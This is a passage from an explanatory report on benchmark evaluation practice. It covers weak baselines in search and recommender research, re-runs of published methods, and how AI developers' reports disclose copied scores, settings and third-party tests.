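They then added five neural models to the tuned baseline. In the larger of their two set-ups, the baseline scored 0.3033. Four models changed this score by less than 0.005 in either direction, and only DRMM improved it significantly, to 0.3152. The test covered one software library's versions of the models, trained on limited data. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports that Yates and colleagues later reached the same conclusion with more models and entirely different code.

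DRMM also shows the limits of surveying published scores. In the new experiment, it improved a strong system, though by about half as much as the rise from 0.255 to 0.279 that its original authors had reported. The published scores alone made that gain look illusory, because the baseline was around the TREC median and the improved score was still below RM3 with default settings. A survey covering many years can establish that gains have not accumulated, but not which techniques would survive a fair test or why a particular paper used a weak baseline. Its authors may have overlooked better results, tuned their own system more than the baseline, or studied speed, for which they did not need the highest score.

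Some gains held up well. In January 2019 Nogueira and Cho applied BERT, a language model Google had trained on large amounts of general text, to MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Systems were scored on how near the top of their results the first relevant passage appeared. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports that the best test score before BERT was 0.281, and that BERT scored 0.359 less than a week later. At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks. At TREC that year, systems built on BERT did substantially better than older neural systems, regardless of which team had built them.

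Scores also rose on the older benchmark, Robust04. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2020) reported a score of 0.384 with a version of Google's T5 model that had not been trained on that collection. This was above the 2009 record and more than nine points above the paper's own baseline of BM25 and RM3. Some researchers had suspected that inconsistent relevance judgments limited measurable progress, but scores on Robust04 had stalled below any such limit. Lin withdrew the earlier criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), an essay for the same journal's December 2019 issue. The two episodes are compatible, since weak baselines had made small gains look important, while the gain from BERT soon stood out because it was large and others quickly repeated it.

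### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since given researchers many more settings to vary. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods that use a language model to rewrite or expand a query. The original papers had used different models, prompts and datasets, and mostly searched with BM25. The study ran every method through the same software on nine datasets, with BM25 and two neural search methods. Several reformulation methods reliably helped BM25, but the gains often shrank or turned into losses with neural search. One of the neural search methods already adds related terms, so a longer query may add little.

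Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, found the same dependence in a method that reorders search results. A language model judges whether each passage is relevant and also compares it with a reference text. On one TREC dataset the method added 0.197 to the score of BM25 but only 0.013 to that of a stronger first search. (The measure, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing the most relevant documents high among the first ten.)

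Ghosh and Chatterjee first had to get the method to work. The version they built from the original paper's text alone scored 0.24, compared with the published 0.66. The original authors' public code revealed eight choices that the paper did not mention. The most damaging omission was that the program has to read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", not "Yes" and "No". Correcting this alone raised the score to 0.55. With all eight choices in place, their results on the TREC data came within 1.6% of the published ones on average. The published scores were therefore sound, but nobody could have reproduced them from the paper alone. Someone who had used the failed version as a baseline would have beaten it easily and might never have noticed the fault, because the program ran without an error message.

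Even BM25's scores depend on the implementation. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) compares implementations on a collection of research articles about COVID-19. A common Python package scored 0.459, and Anserini, the toolkit that Lin's group used, scored 0.656. A new system that scored 0.60 would be far ahead of the first and clearly behind the second, and its authors could accurately label either baseline "BM25".

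Some audits confirm the published scores. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) repeated the evaluation on BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, with the official code and the original models. For all eight systems that also appeared in the original evaluation, the new scores matched the old ones exactly or within rounding. A published score can be highly reliable when other people have the code, the data and the model. But a reproducible score can still be a poor baseline, because it may come from a weak system.

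### Shared evaluations and registers of runs

TREC itself was meant to make comparisons fair, so its organisers give every team the same documents and topics and score all runs in the same way. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a similar current task, which tests whether search systems still perform well as the web changes. The task's second edition had 28 registered teams, 14 of which submitted a total of 73 runs.

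A shared task covers only the systems that enter it. Most of the weak baselines in the audits come from later papers, written when the collection was public and researchers could choose their own baselines. TREC recorded the best score every year, but authors and reviewers paid little attention to it. Researchers also kept altering the collections. Armstrong and colleagues counted 83 variants of 11 original collections in their 108 papers, so few results could be compared directly. Researchers in speech recognition and music retrieval did better at tracking the best scores across their fields, according to Kharazmi and colleagues. When music researchers saw that they had stopped improving on some tasks, they moved on to other problems.

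Armstrong and colleagues built a public register, EvaluatIR, where researchers could upload their runs and compare them with everyone else's. A reviewer could have used it to check within minutes whether a "significant improvement" was competitive. Armstrong and colleagues foresaw that authors who used the register would risk rejection, because few new methods could match established systems. Lin reports that by 2018 the register had never caught on and several similar efforts had also failed.

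Registers that come with useful software may have better prospects. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) gives the BRIGHT benchmark baselines that others can rerun in maintained toolkits, and Bigdeli and colleagues published their prompts, settings and runs with a public leaderboard. Lin wanted researchers to go further and submit the program itself, which the organisers would run on hidden test data, but doubted that technology would be enough. A researcher who adopts stronger baselines while everyone else keeps the weak ones will publish less for the same work, so Lin asked conference chairs to impose the higher standard on all authors at once.

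## Re-running recommender systems against tuned baselines

Published scores alone could not show which retrieval methods would keep their advantage in a fair comparison. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products, have repeatedly made such comparisons since 2019. When they ran newly published methods with the original code and compared them with older, simpler methods whose settings they had carefully tuned, most of the claimed advantages disappeared.

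### How recommender systems predict

A recommender system works from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the rest record a rating or just that the user watched the film or bought the book. The task is either to predict missing ratings or to give each user a short list of items, which is called top-n recommendation. Researchers test these lists by hiding some of each user's past choices beforehand and counting how many appear in the list.

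Nearest-neighbour methods date back to the 1990s. An item-based one recommends a film if the people who watched the user's favourites also tended to watch it. For yes-or-no data, the similarity formula in Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, comes down to

similarity = (users who chose both items) / (√(users of the first × users of the second) + h).

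The shrink term, h, lowers the similarity of items with few users. Suppose two films each had four viewers, three of whom watched both. With h = 0, their similarity is 3/4, while two obscure films that share their only viewer get a 1 on much less evidence. With h = 4, the values are 3/8 and 1/5, so the better-supported pair ranks higher. The number of neighbours is another setting, so two systems both called "nearest neighbour" can differ a lot in quality.

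Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adds the products. One pair of numbers might come to reflect how much the user likes action and how much action a film contains, although nobody assigns these meanings. The system learns the numbers by adjusting them until its predictions fit the known ratings. Someone has to choose how long the lists are, how strongly to discourage extreme values and when to stop training.

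Choosing such settings is called tuning. To tune a model, researchers normally split the data into three parts. They train the model on the first, compare settings on the second (the validation data) and keep the third (the test data) for the final score.

### Neural recommenders from 2015 to 2018

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four conference series from these years for long papers that proposed a deep-learning method for top-n recommendation, and found 18. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes, at least one of its datasets was available, and the original split into training and test data was available or could be recreated. When something was missing, they wrote to the paper's authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers met the criteria.

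For each of the seven neural methods, the researchers kept the original data, measures and published settings. They then added simple baselines: a single list of the most popular items for all users, nearest-neighbour methods, and two methods that follow random steps between users and the items they chose. An automatic search tried 35 combinations of settings for each tunable baseline. Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than these baselines.

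*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) is an extended study that covered more conferences. It found 26 relevant papers, 12 of which had a reproducible set-up, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each baseline. The simplest methods outperformed the neural methods in eight of the 12 cases. The study also added older learning methods, such as matrix factorisation and linear models (which score an item by a weighted sum of the user's other choices). With these included, only one neural method was clearly better than the older ones, and only on one dataset.

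That method was Mult-VAE, which compresses a user's history and reconstructs it with likely additions. In the first study, it beat the best simple baseline by 10% to 20%. Its gain over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was smaller and depended on the measure. On Netflix film ratings, Mult-VAE's top 50 recommendations contained 41.4% of the hidden items, and SLIM's contained 40.0%. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, the two scored almost the same, 0.3756 and 0.3745.

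The result for Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF) had wider consequences because many later papers used this 2017 method as their baseline. NCF replaces the multiplication in matrix factorisation with a neural network. On a set of one million film ratings, it placed the item hidden for testing among its first ten recommendations for 71.2% of users, compared with 67.2% for the best simple method and 71.6% for SLIM. On the other dataset, item-based nearest neighbours beat it on every measure. A new method could therefore beat NCF and still be worse than methods left out of the comparison. Training on the film ratings took four hours for NCF and four minutes for SLIM.

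### How the comparisons became unfair

Unequal tuning was the most striking fault. Researchers put much more effort into tuning their own methods than the baselines, and many papers did not explain how they had tuned the baselines. One team compared its method, CMN, with item-based nearest neighbours but left out the shrink term. The auditors' tuned nearest-neighbour methods beat CMN on most measures for two of its three datasets.

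Giving every method the same settings can make a comparison unfair, because different methods need embeddings of different lengths. In the evaluation of ConvNCF, another method in the audit, all baselines had embeddings of 64 numbers. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) cites work in which an old form of matrix factorisation, previously held back by identical settings, became highly competitive with embeddings of thousands of numbers.

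Other authors copied settings or scores for their baselines from earlier papers instead of tuning the baselines themselves. The team behind a method called MCRec took its baselines' settings from papers that had used different data. *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues, 2023) criticises many papers on graph-based recommenders for adopting results from earlier papers without checking that they hold in the new set-up.

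In at least seven of the twelve reproducible papers, the code used the test data to decide when to stop training or which result to report. A neural network's score fluctuates from one pass through the training data to the next, so choosing the pass with the best test score partly selects for luck. Some authors took the best value of each measure separately, possibly from different passes, so no single version of the model may have achieved all the reported scores.

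The largest error came from the way the data was split. On the training and test data its authors shared, SpectralCF found 50% more of the hidden film choices than the best simple baseline. But popular films made up a far larger share of that test data than they would in the random sample the paper described. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random splits and retuned all the methods. SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations then contained 18.4% of the hidden items, slightly less than the list of most popular films (18.5%) and far less than the best simple method (29.1%). Ferrari Dacrema's team asked SpectralCF's authors about the original split but received no explanation.

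Other teams were more helpful. Two supplied unpublished code, and the NeuRec team tried to help the auditors find out why its published scores could not be reproduced, but they never found the reason. Nobody replied about ten of the fourteen papers that remained non-reproducible. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest that baselines are neglected partly because of confirmation bias, the heavy resources tuning requires, and the rewards for publishing new methods. Even an honest researcher will look harder for mistakes when their own method performs badly than when a baseline does.

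### Old methods on MovieLens 10M

MovieLens 10M is a public collection of ten million film ratings. In the usual test, researchers hide a random tenth of the ratings, predict them, and measure the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. New methods reported at leading conferences lowered the RMSE from 0.7815 in 2013 to 0.7634 in 2017, and all of them had much lower error than the basic matrix factorisation baselines in the same papers.

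In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) re-ran two versions of matrix factorisation. They trained one by gradually correcting its errors. The other, a Bayesian version, averages over many plausible sets of embeddings.

| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when Rendle and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, gradual correction | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
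| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| The same, with the date of each rating | – | 0.7587 |
| The same, with dates and viewing patterns | – | 0.7485 |
| Best newly proposed method (2017) | 0.7634 | – |

The basic Bayesian version only matched the best new method, since a difference of 0.0001 means little. Adding the date of each rating, an idea from 2009, made it clearly better than every new method. For the lowest figure, the researchers described viewing patterns using data that included which films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves. They report that the error was slightly higher without this information.

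Rendle and colleagues achieved the low errors without an enormous search. For the version in the first row, they compared eight combinations of two settings, in a range that had worked in an earlier competition. They used embeddings of up to 512 numbers, but even with 64 the error was 0.7756, well below the published figures. Experience seems to have mattered more than the search, since Koren had developed two of the older methods they adapted and Rendle had written the software. The older methods therefore received unusually good treatment, and Rendle and colleagues accept that the newer ones might also improve with more careful tuning.

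The earlier papers had followed accepted practice by using public data and a simple, documented test, and by searching for good settings. Many also reported standard deviations, and by that measure their gains were statistically significant. But a significance test only accounts for variation within one set-up, so it can't detect a badly configured baseline that gets nearly the same bad score on every run. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its Bayesian baseline, while the gap between the published and re-run scores for that method was about 0.056, more than a hundred times as large.

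Publishing the code does not solve this either, because anyone who runs it will get the same poor baseline. A search for the best settings helps only if it includes the right ones. Someone who knows a method well may shuffle the data or choose certain starting values without thinking to mention it, and an outsider may never try either step. An AI developer that tests a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness could make the same kind of error, and repeating the test would not reveal it.

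The published numbers gave reason for caution. The first row of the table shows two errors, 0.8256 and 0.803, because earlier papers listed essentially the same method under two names. The difference of more than 0.02 must have come from how people set the method up. This was larger than the whole improvement from new methods between 2013 and 2017.

Rendle and colleagues contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a contest to cut the error of the company's own recommender by 10%. Contestants had a strong incentive to improve old methods, whereas a researcher who improved an old baseline on MovieLens would have had trouble publishing the result. On one part of the Netflix data, the error of basic matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 as successive teams found better ways to run it. That drop was larger than the leading entry's improvement from 0.8712 to 0.8616 in the year between the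 contest's two progress prizes.

They propose that authors stop running many baselines from scratch and rely instead on standard benchmarks whose baselines the research community has tuned over time. In effect, this defends copying scores, but only when the data, the split and the metric are the same and other people have had good reason to improve the baseline's score.

### Graph, diffusion and language-model recommenders

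Later audits found many of the old faults in newer kinds of recommender, but some results held up. Graph-based methods treat users and items as points in a network, joined by past choices. Anelli and colleagues replicated the results of six such methods on three common datasets. When they compared these methods with traditional ones, the ranking changed from one dataset to another. According to Benigni and colleagues, traditional methods did surprisingly well on some datasets, while at least some graph methods were better on others.

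*Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, a 2025 audit of ten graph-based papers, found faulty data splits and test information that had leaked into training. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined recommenders that try to infer what a user wants to achieve, and found that each performed worse than at least one traditional model. Shehzad and colleagues note that none of the papers had published the code for its baselines, although sharing code for the new method has become more common.

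Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data step by step. Benigni and colleagues examined four papers from the 2023 and 2024 SIGIR conferences that applied these models to recommendation. They trained the models ten times with the published settings and compared them with 18 tuned baselines. For every paper, at least one baseline matched or beat the new method. Only 25% of the reported results were fully reproducible, according to *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026), a summary of the journal issue containing the study's final version.

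The paper on DiffRec, one of the four methods, reported a ranking-quality score of 0.0451 on a set of Amazon book ratings. The new runs averaged 0.0450. Item-based nearest neighbours, a method at least 25 years old, scored 0.0743, while DiffRec's best variant scored 0.0566.

For another diffusion method, GiffCF, the published score was doubtful. According to its paper, GiffCF's settings were tuned on the test data, and it scored 0.0962 on the set of one million film ratings, compared with 0.0922 for the best of the main baselines. Ten new runs with the same settings averaged 0.0842, with a standard deviation of 0.0121, so a single run could land above or below the baselines by chance. When Benigni and colleagues tuned GiffCF on the validation data instead, the average fell to 0.0712. On another dataset, GiffCF beat several baselines. None of the four original papers reported how much its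 results varied between runs.

A fourth method, DDRM, had missing files, which its developers added for all their datasets in response to an email. *RecFusion*, a 2023 paper proposing a diffusion recommender, included strong baselines from the start. It reported that a simple linear model beat its recommender on every dataset.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still see strong potential in diffusion recommenders. In *Eval4DiRec*, they built a common framework for testing 14 of them. They accept the need for controlled baselines and do not assume that diffusion methods are better than others. A common framework can show which diffusion method performs best, but that method may still lose to a well-tuned linear model.

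Recommenders built on large language models have produced some of the largest reported gains. Liu (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, tested up to 17 large models on five datasets. The models outperformed conventional recommenders by up to 5% at predicting clicks and by up to 170% at predicting a user's next choice, but were too slow for real-time use. These are maximum gains, and the larger one especially should be checked against carefully tuned older methods. Such a check also has more variables to control. *RecRankerEval* (2025), a framework for re-examining one of these systems, varies the choice of users, the initial recommender that supplies candidates, the data, the language model and the method of further training.

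### What a re-run can and cannot settle

Running the code exposed faults that published scores would not show, but the auditors could do this for only some papers. They chose papers from prominent conferences and had to drop those without usable code or data, which removed 14 of the 26 in the extended study. Authors who share their code may be more careful than those who do not, so the missing papers could be worse. The diffusion audit covered only four papers. A result such as "eleven of twelve" is strong evidence that the problem was common at these conferences, but it does not estimate how common the problem is across all recommender research.

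The auditors' comparisons were unequal too. They generally tuned the baselines afresh but ran the new methods with their published settings. This is reasonable when the data and the test are unchanged, since the original researchers had already had a chance to find good settings. But researchers facing a stronger baseline might work harder on their own method. Benigni and colleagues acknowledge that DiffRec could improve with a wider search for settings, and conclude only that the original experiments did not support the claim that it was competitive. In their view, researchers who propose a new method bear the burden of proof.

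The auditors' search procedure also affects the result. *Towards Fair and Rigorous Evaluations* (2024) compared procedures for finding the best settings and found that different procedures suited simple and complex recommenders. An auditor who uses one procedure for every baseline may therefore miss the best settings for some of them. That would make the old methods look weaker than they are, so it cannot explain why the old methods won.

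Re-runs also tend to use the same data and measures as the original study. On a dataset of product reviews, CMN beat all the personalised baselines, but recommending the same popular items to everyone worked better. Repeating the original comparison, which left out that option, would have confirmed CMN's success. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of 51 replication papers from a leading conference, finds that such work has improved transparency but mostly follows the field's experimental conventions.

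Finally, re-running takes a lot of computing. The extended study used 253 days of computing time to train 41,000 models, and the diffusion study used 1.87 years. Benigni and colleagues still could not retune GiffCF on its other datasets because it often needed more memory than their graphics card had. Where authors had not shared the code for their baselines, auditors could show that a better baseline was possible but often could not determine why the original had scored so poorly.

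## What AI developers' reports disclose about their comparisons

Auditors exposed weak baselines in recommender research by running code that the original researchers had shared. Few people could re-run everything in a language model report, so most readers depend on what the developer discloses about where its scores came from and how it got them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that copied scores are common and fairly easy to spot, but that the settings used to produce the scores are much harder to find.

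### Forty reports on open-weight models

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The sample came from the Hugging Face transformers library, a public collection of code for running such models. In November 2026 the library contained 171 architectures for text-generating models, but the documentation for 80 of them linked no paper. Türkoğlu excluded papers that were too old, did not name the model or covered only one component, which left 64 reports. Türkoğlu then drew 40 of these at random, roughly in proportion to the number from each year.

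Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered the same questions about every report, with a quotation and page number for each answer. A script checked that the quotations appeared in the reports, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No human has checked the answers yet. The first two models gave different answers for about six of the 40 reports on whether the developer had re-run its rivals' models, and for about seven on whether it had copied scores, so the totals could be off by a few.

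The table groups Türkoğlu's codings by the year of the report.

| | 2020–2023 | 2024 | 2025–2026 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in the sample | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 |
| Re-ran all comparison models under one set-up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Copied some or all comparison scores | 9 | 8 | 5 | 22 |
| Copied none | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Copying unclear (coded "NR") | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Included any third-party evaluation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

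Of the 22 reports with copied scores, 18 combined them with scores that the developer had measured itself, so a single table can contain both kinds of baseline. Full re-runs look more common in recent reports, but four out of twelve is too few to establish a trend. Developers also don't always keep up the practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, re-ran every comparison model for its V3 report in 2024, but only some for its V4 report in 2026.

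Developers sometimes have to copy another model's reported scores because they cannot run the model themselves. Türkoğlu therefore asks developers to re-run what they can and mark the rest as copied. Without that label, readers cannot tell whether a gap in scores comes from the models or from the way two companies tested them.

A full re-run makes the origin of each score clear, but the comparison may still be unfair, because a pipeline that a company builds while developing its own model may suit that model best. An outside evaluation would help to detect this. Of the 40 reports, only the one for Mistral 7B, released by the French company Mistral AI in 2023, had both a full re-run and a third-party evaluation. Mistral re-ran all benchmarks for its rivals in its own evaluation pipeline, and human raters carried out the third-party evaluation.

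Only four reports mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and none of the 26 from 2024 onwards did. This omission matters a great deal for a claim that a new training method works, since the gain might be luck, but less for a capability threshold, which applies to the model the developer actually has. For a threshold, it is more useful to know how much the same model's score varies when someone repeats the test.

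The sample includes Google's open Gemma models but not Gemini or the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also leaves out the 80 architectures without a linked paper, which are probably the worst documented. Some of the older reports are research papers on small models that no safety rule would cover. The figures are good evidence that copying is normal among developers of open models, but only suggestive for the companies whose models come closest to thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

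These reports would not be enough to enforce a compute threshold either. Only 12 of the 40 state how much compute the developer used. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from the model's size and the number of tokens in the training data, and 29 reports give the token count. A regulator would have to ask the developer for the compute figure.

### Missing settings in the public record

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at many more scores in much less detail. They built a public website that covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. The results come from a shared database that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. Contributors upload some results directly, and software imports others from leaderboards and the logs of common harnesses.

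For each combination of model, benchmark and measure, the website checks whether the database contains the settings needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, it requires only the temperature and the maximum output length. For tests in which a model acts on its own over many steps, it also requires the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one required setting was missing for 48,698 of 50,461 combinations, or 96.5%. The output limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

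Reuel and colleagues also compared developers' and third parties' entries for 180 model-benchmark pairs that had scores from both in the database. On average, the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained 0.0%.

The appendices do not establish that developers withhold their settings. A setting counts as missing whenever its field in the database is empty, and the calculation includes no check against the original report. Both fields are optional, so a contributor can enter a developer's score and omit a temperature printed beside it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field may be empty "by choice or because the information was not captured".

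How scores enter the database probably widens the gap between developers and third parties. Settings in a harness log can be imported automatically, but someone has to find and copy the settings behind a figure in a launch announcement. The database can also lose information about third parties' tests. For example, the appendix shows a record of GPT-4o's results from HELM, a public harness from Stanford University, that lists the harness version as "unknown". An average of exactly zero across 180 pairs also looks more like a gap in data entry than many companies' combined choices, though it could be both.

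A second finding has the same weakness. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for, such as its purpose, its limitations and how to interpret its scores. Much of this documentation comes from descriptions written by an automated tool, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. The median is therefore close to the score of a benchmark that the tool has not yet processed, and is weak evidence of how well creators document their benchmarks.

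The 96.5% figure reliably describes what users can repeat from the database alone, but it overestimates how often developers withhold settings by an unknown amount. The group behind the website, the EvalEval Coalition, takes a stricter view in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, where it treats "every absent field as a claim not made". That rule is reasonable for a database but unfair to a developer whose settings are in a document that nobody has transcribed.

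The test is also lenient in that an ordinary benchmark result doesn't need a prompt, a shot count or a grading method to pass. OLMoE's developers, for example, report that they ran all evaluations themselves with five worked examples. Reporting this would earn them no credit under the test, while a developer that disclosed only a temperature and an output limit would pass.

### Which faults carry over from the older audits

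The problem with copied scores applies most directly to language models. Developers usually test on the same questions as their rivals, but the prompt, harness and grader may differ. Rendle and colleagues defended copying scores only between identical tests, and it is hard to show that two companies' tests were identical.

Unequal tuning is only partly a problem when developers compare language models. Researchers who use matrix factorisation as a baseline have to train it themselves and may do so badly, whereas a competitor's language model has already been trained by a company with a strong incentive to make it good. Elicitation can still be unequal, for example if a developer refines prompts and tools for its own model over months but spends only an afternoon on the competitor's. Readers can rarely compare the two efforts from the developers' reports.

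The auditors' remedy also applies only in part. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could retrain each baseline with many settings, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5. Outsiders can try many prompts or harnesses, and a higher score would show that the baseline was too weak. But if they don't find one, they still don't know whether the developer could have got a higher score from the model.

Developers can choose their benchmarks as freely as retrieval researchers could. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared published scores for Indian models with those for four of the world's highest-ranked models.

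| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B (India) | Best of the four leading models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6 | Not reported |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 98.6 | Not reported |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 81.7 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 64.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Not reported | 92.5 |

A reader who saw only the first two rows might think Sarvam-105B was close to the best models available. The leading developers have a good reason to leave these benchmarks out, since strong models now score too close to the maximum for the results to separate them. But this leaves few benchmarks on which a regulator could compare the models from published scores, and the developers on both sides chose those benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain also cannot tell whether a score is missing because the developer never ran the test or because it kept the result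 private.

Another fault in several recommender papers, revealed by their code, was that test data had influenced the published results. Language models may well have a similar problem when benchmark questions end up in their training data, but readers can't detect it from the reports, and outsiders can hardly ever search the training data for those questions. Türkoğlu found that only two of the 40 reports described the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it, though the count is uncertain because the coders agreed least often on this question.

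Language models are easier to audit than recommenders in one respect, because anyone with an account can test a commercial language model through its public interface. Auditors of recommenders depended on shared code and data. Reuel and colleagues list 213 results for GPT-5, 186 of them from third parties. This much third-party testing is unusual, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their whole collection have results from only one source.

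Public access is also less useful for checking the abilities that worry regulators most. A released model may refuse to answer questions about pathogens, so an outsider may measure its safeguards instead of its knowledge. The developer can test a version without those safeguards. Outsiders can check a developer's scores in mathematics or programming fairly well, but they may need special access to check scores related to biological weapons.

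The gains also differ in size. In recommender research, a change of set-up could outweigh years of reported gains. A different prompt is very unlikely to explain the gap of more than 53 points between Sarvam-105B and the best leading model on Humanity's Last Exam. Like BERT's improvement on older search systems, a gap this large can remain even if the comparison is careless. Large gaps make distant generations of models easy to tell apart, but the comparisons that decide duties often involve smaller ones. It is hardest to decide whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or "notably more capable" than the last one, when the two models' scores are close.

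### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards are meant to make these faults visible. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The information has to be in the report itself, so a reference to another document does not count.

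Several criteria concern the settings that can distort a comparison. The developer must state which model version it tested, which safeguards were active, and which elicitation methods it used, including prompts, tools and the harness. For full credit, it must also give the temperature and other sampling settings, state the time or token limits, and explain in detail how it designed the prompts. Other criteria require the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions or an explanation of why there are none.

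McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last point with a hypothetical model. It scores 47.3% in the standard test, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, longer limits and the best of five attempts. Under a rule with a 60% threshold, the first and last results would lead to opposite decisions, and a report that included only the first would not show this.

STREAM also recommends that developers explain which results would count as strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set those levels before running the test. Human expert performance is usually the preferred comparison. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another reference point.

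Developers of models that are not at the frontier can use a stronger model as a reference point. A small company may not be able to afford a study with human experts, but it can show that its model scores lower than a leading one on the same test. This is evidence that the small company's model is below a threshold only if the leading model is known to be below it. If the leading model is above the threshold, the lower-scoring model could be on either side. As more leading models cross a threshold, small developers would have to compare their models with older ones.

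McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which reference models keep getting stronger, so comparisons with them fail to show when a model has become dangerous in absolute terms. The EU's Code of Practice could allow a similar drift. A fixed reference point, such as human experts' scores, would limit both effects.

STREAM is less strict about comparisons between models than about comparisons with people. A developer that uses human experts must disclose any important differences between the experts' test and the model's. To get full credit for a comparison with another model, a developer must justify the choice and describe the main uncertainties. No criterion expressly requires it to run both models in the same harness, so a score copied from elsewhere might be enough for half a point. A candid developer would list the difference in settings among the uncertainties, but STREAM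 would be stronger if it required this.

A high STREAM score does not mean that a model is safe or that its developer tested it well. A developer can get full marks for describing a bad test completely, though the description lets others see that the test was bad. Some details could help an attacker. STREAM allows developers to withhold these from the public if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms what it has seen.

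STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it does not apply to the tables of mathematics and programming scores in launch announcements. Evaluation Cards cover benchmarks of all kinds, and software compiles them from public information, so they do not depend on developers filling in a form. The website shows who reported each score, which settings are missing and whether other parties' scores for the same model differ. A version for officials replaces the technical fields with plain sentences, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues give no grades, because a developer could advertise a high grade as proof of good testing when it only reflects thorough documentation.

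Governments have begun to give similar advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators specify the configuration they tested and report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error.

There is little evidence yet on whether developers follow any of these standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports on leading models from the spring of 2025. All three had gaps, and all were weak on example test questions and elicitation conditions. The reports came out before STREAM, so the results show what developers disclosed before the standard existed. They are also better evidence that even leading developers leave out important settings than the empty database fields are, because the researchers read the reports themselves.

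Türkoğlu scored the 40 reports on up to five practices, including a full re-run of comparison models and some third-party evaluation. No report met more than three, and 24 met none. OLMoE's report was one of the best. Its developers re-ran every comparison and disclosed their data, token count and compute, so the standard is demanding but achievable.

Supporters expect practice to improve as shared tools spread. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the database behind Evaluation Cards has grown to about 230,000 results, and Batzner predicts that reporting will change once the community sets a new standard. However, Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, and the public register of search results that Armstrong and colleagues built never came into wide use.

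Disclosure also puts the first developer to do it at a disadvantage. Türkoğlu concedes that a claim its authors label as untested looks weaker than one without a label. A lead over another model's score presumably also looks weaker when the developer discloses that it copied the score. Machine learning conferences dealt with this problem by requiring all authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. AI companies publish their launch reports themselves, usually without outside review, so no conference can impose such a requirement on them.

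## Experiments that change the test setup and keep the model

A setting missing from a report matters only if it could have changed the score. Testers can check this by running one model on the same tasks several times and changing one part of the setup each time. Any difference larger than chance then comes from that part, not the model. In recent models, such experiments have found small effects from prompt wording and very large effects from harnesses.

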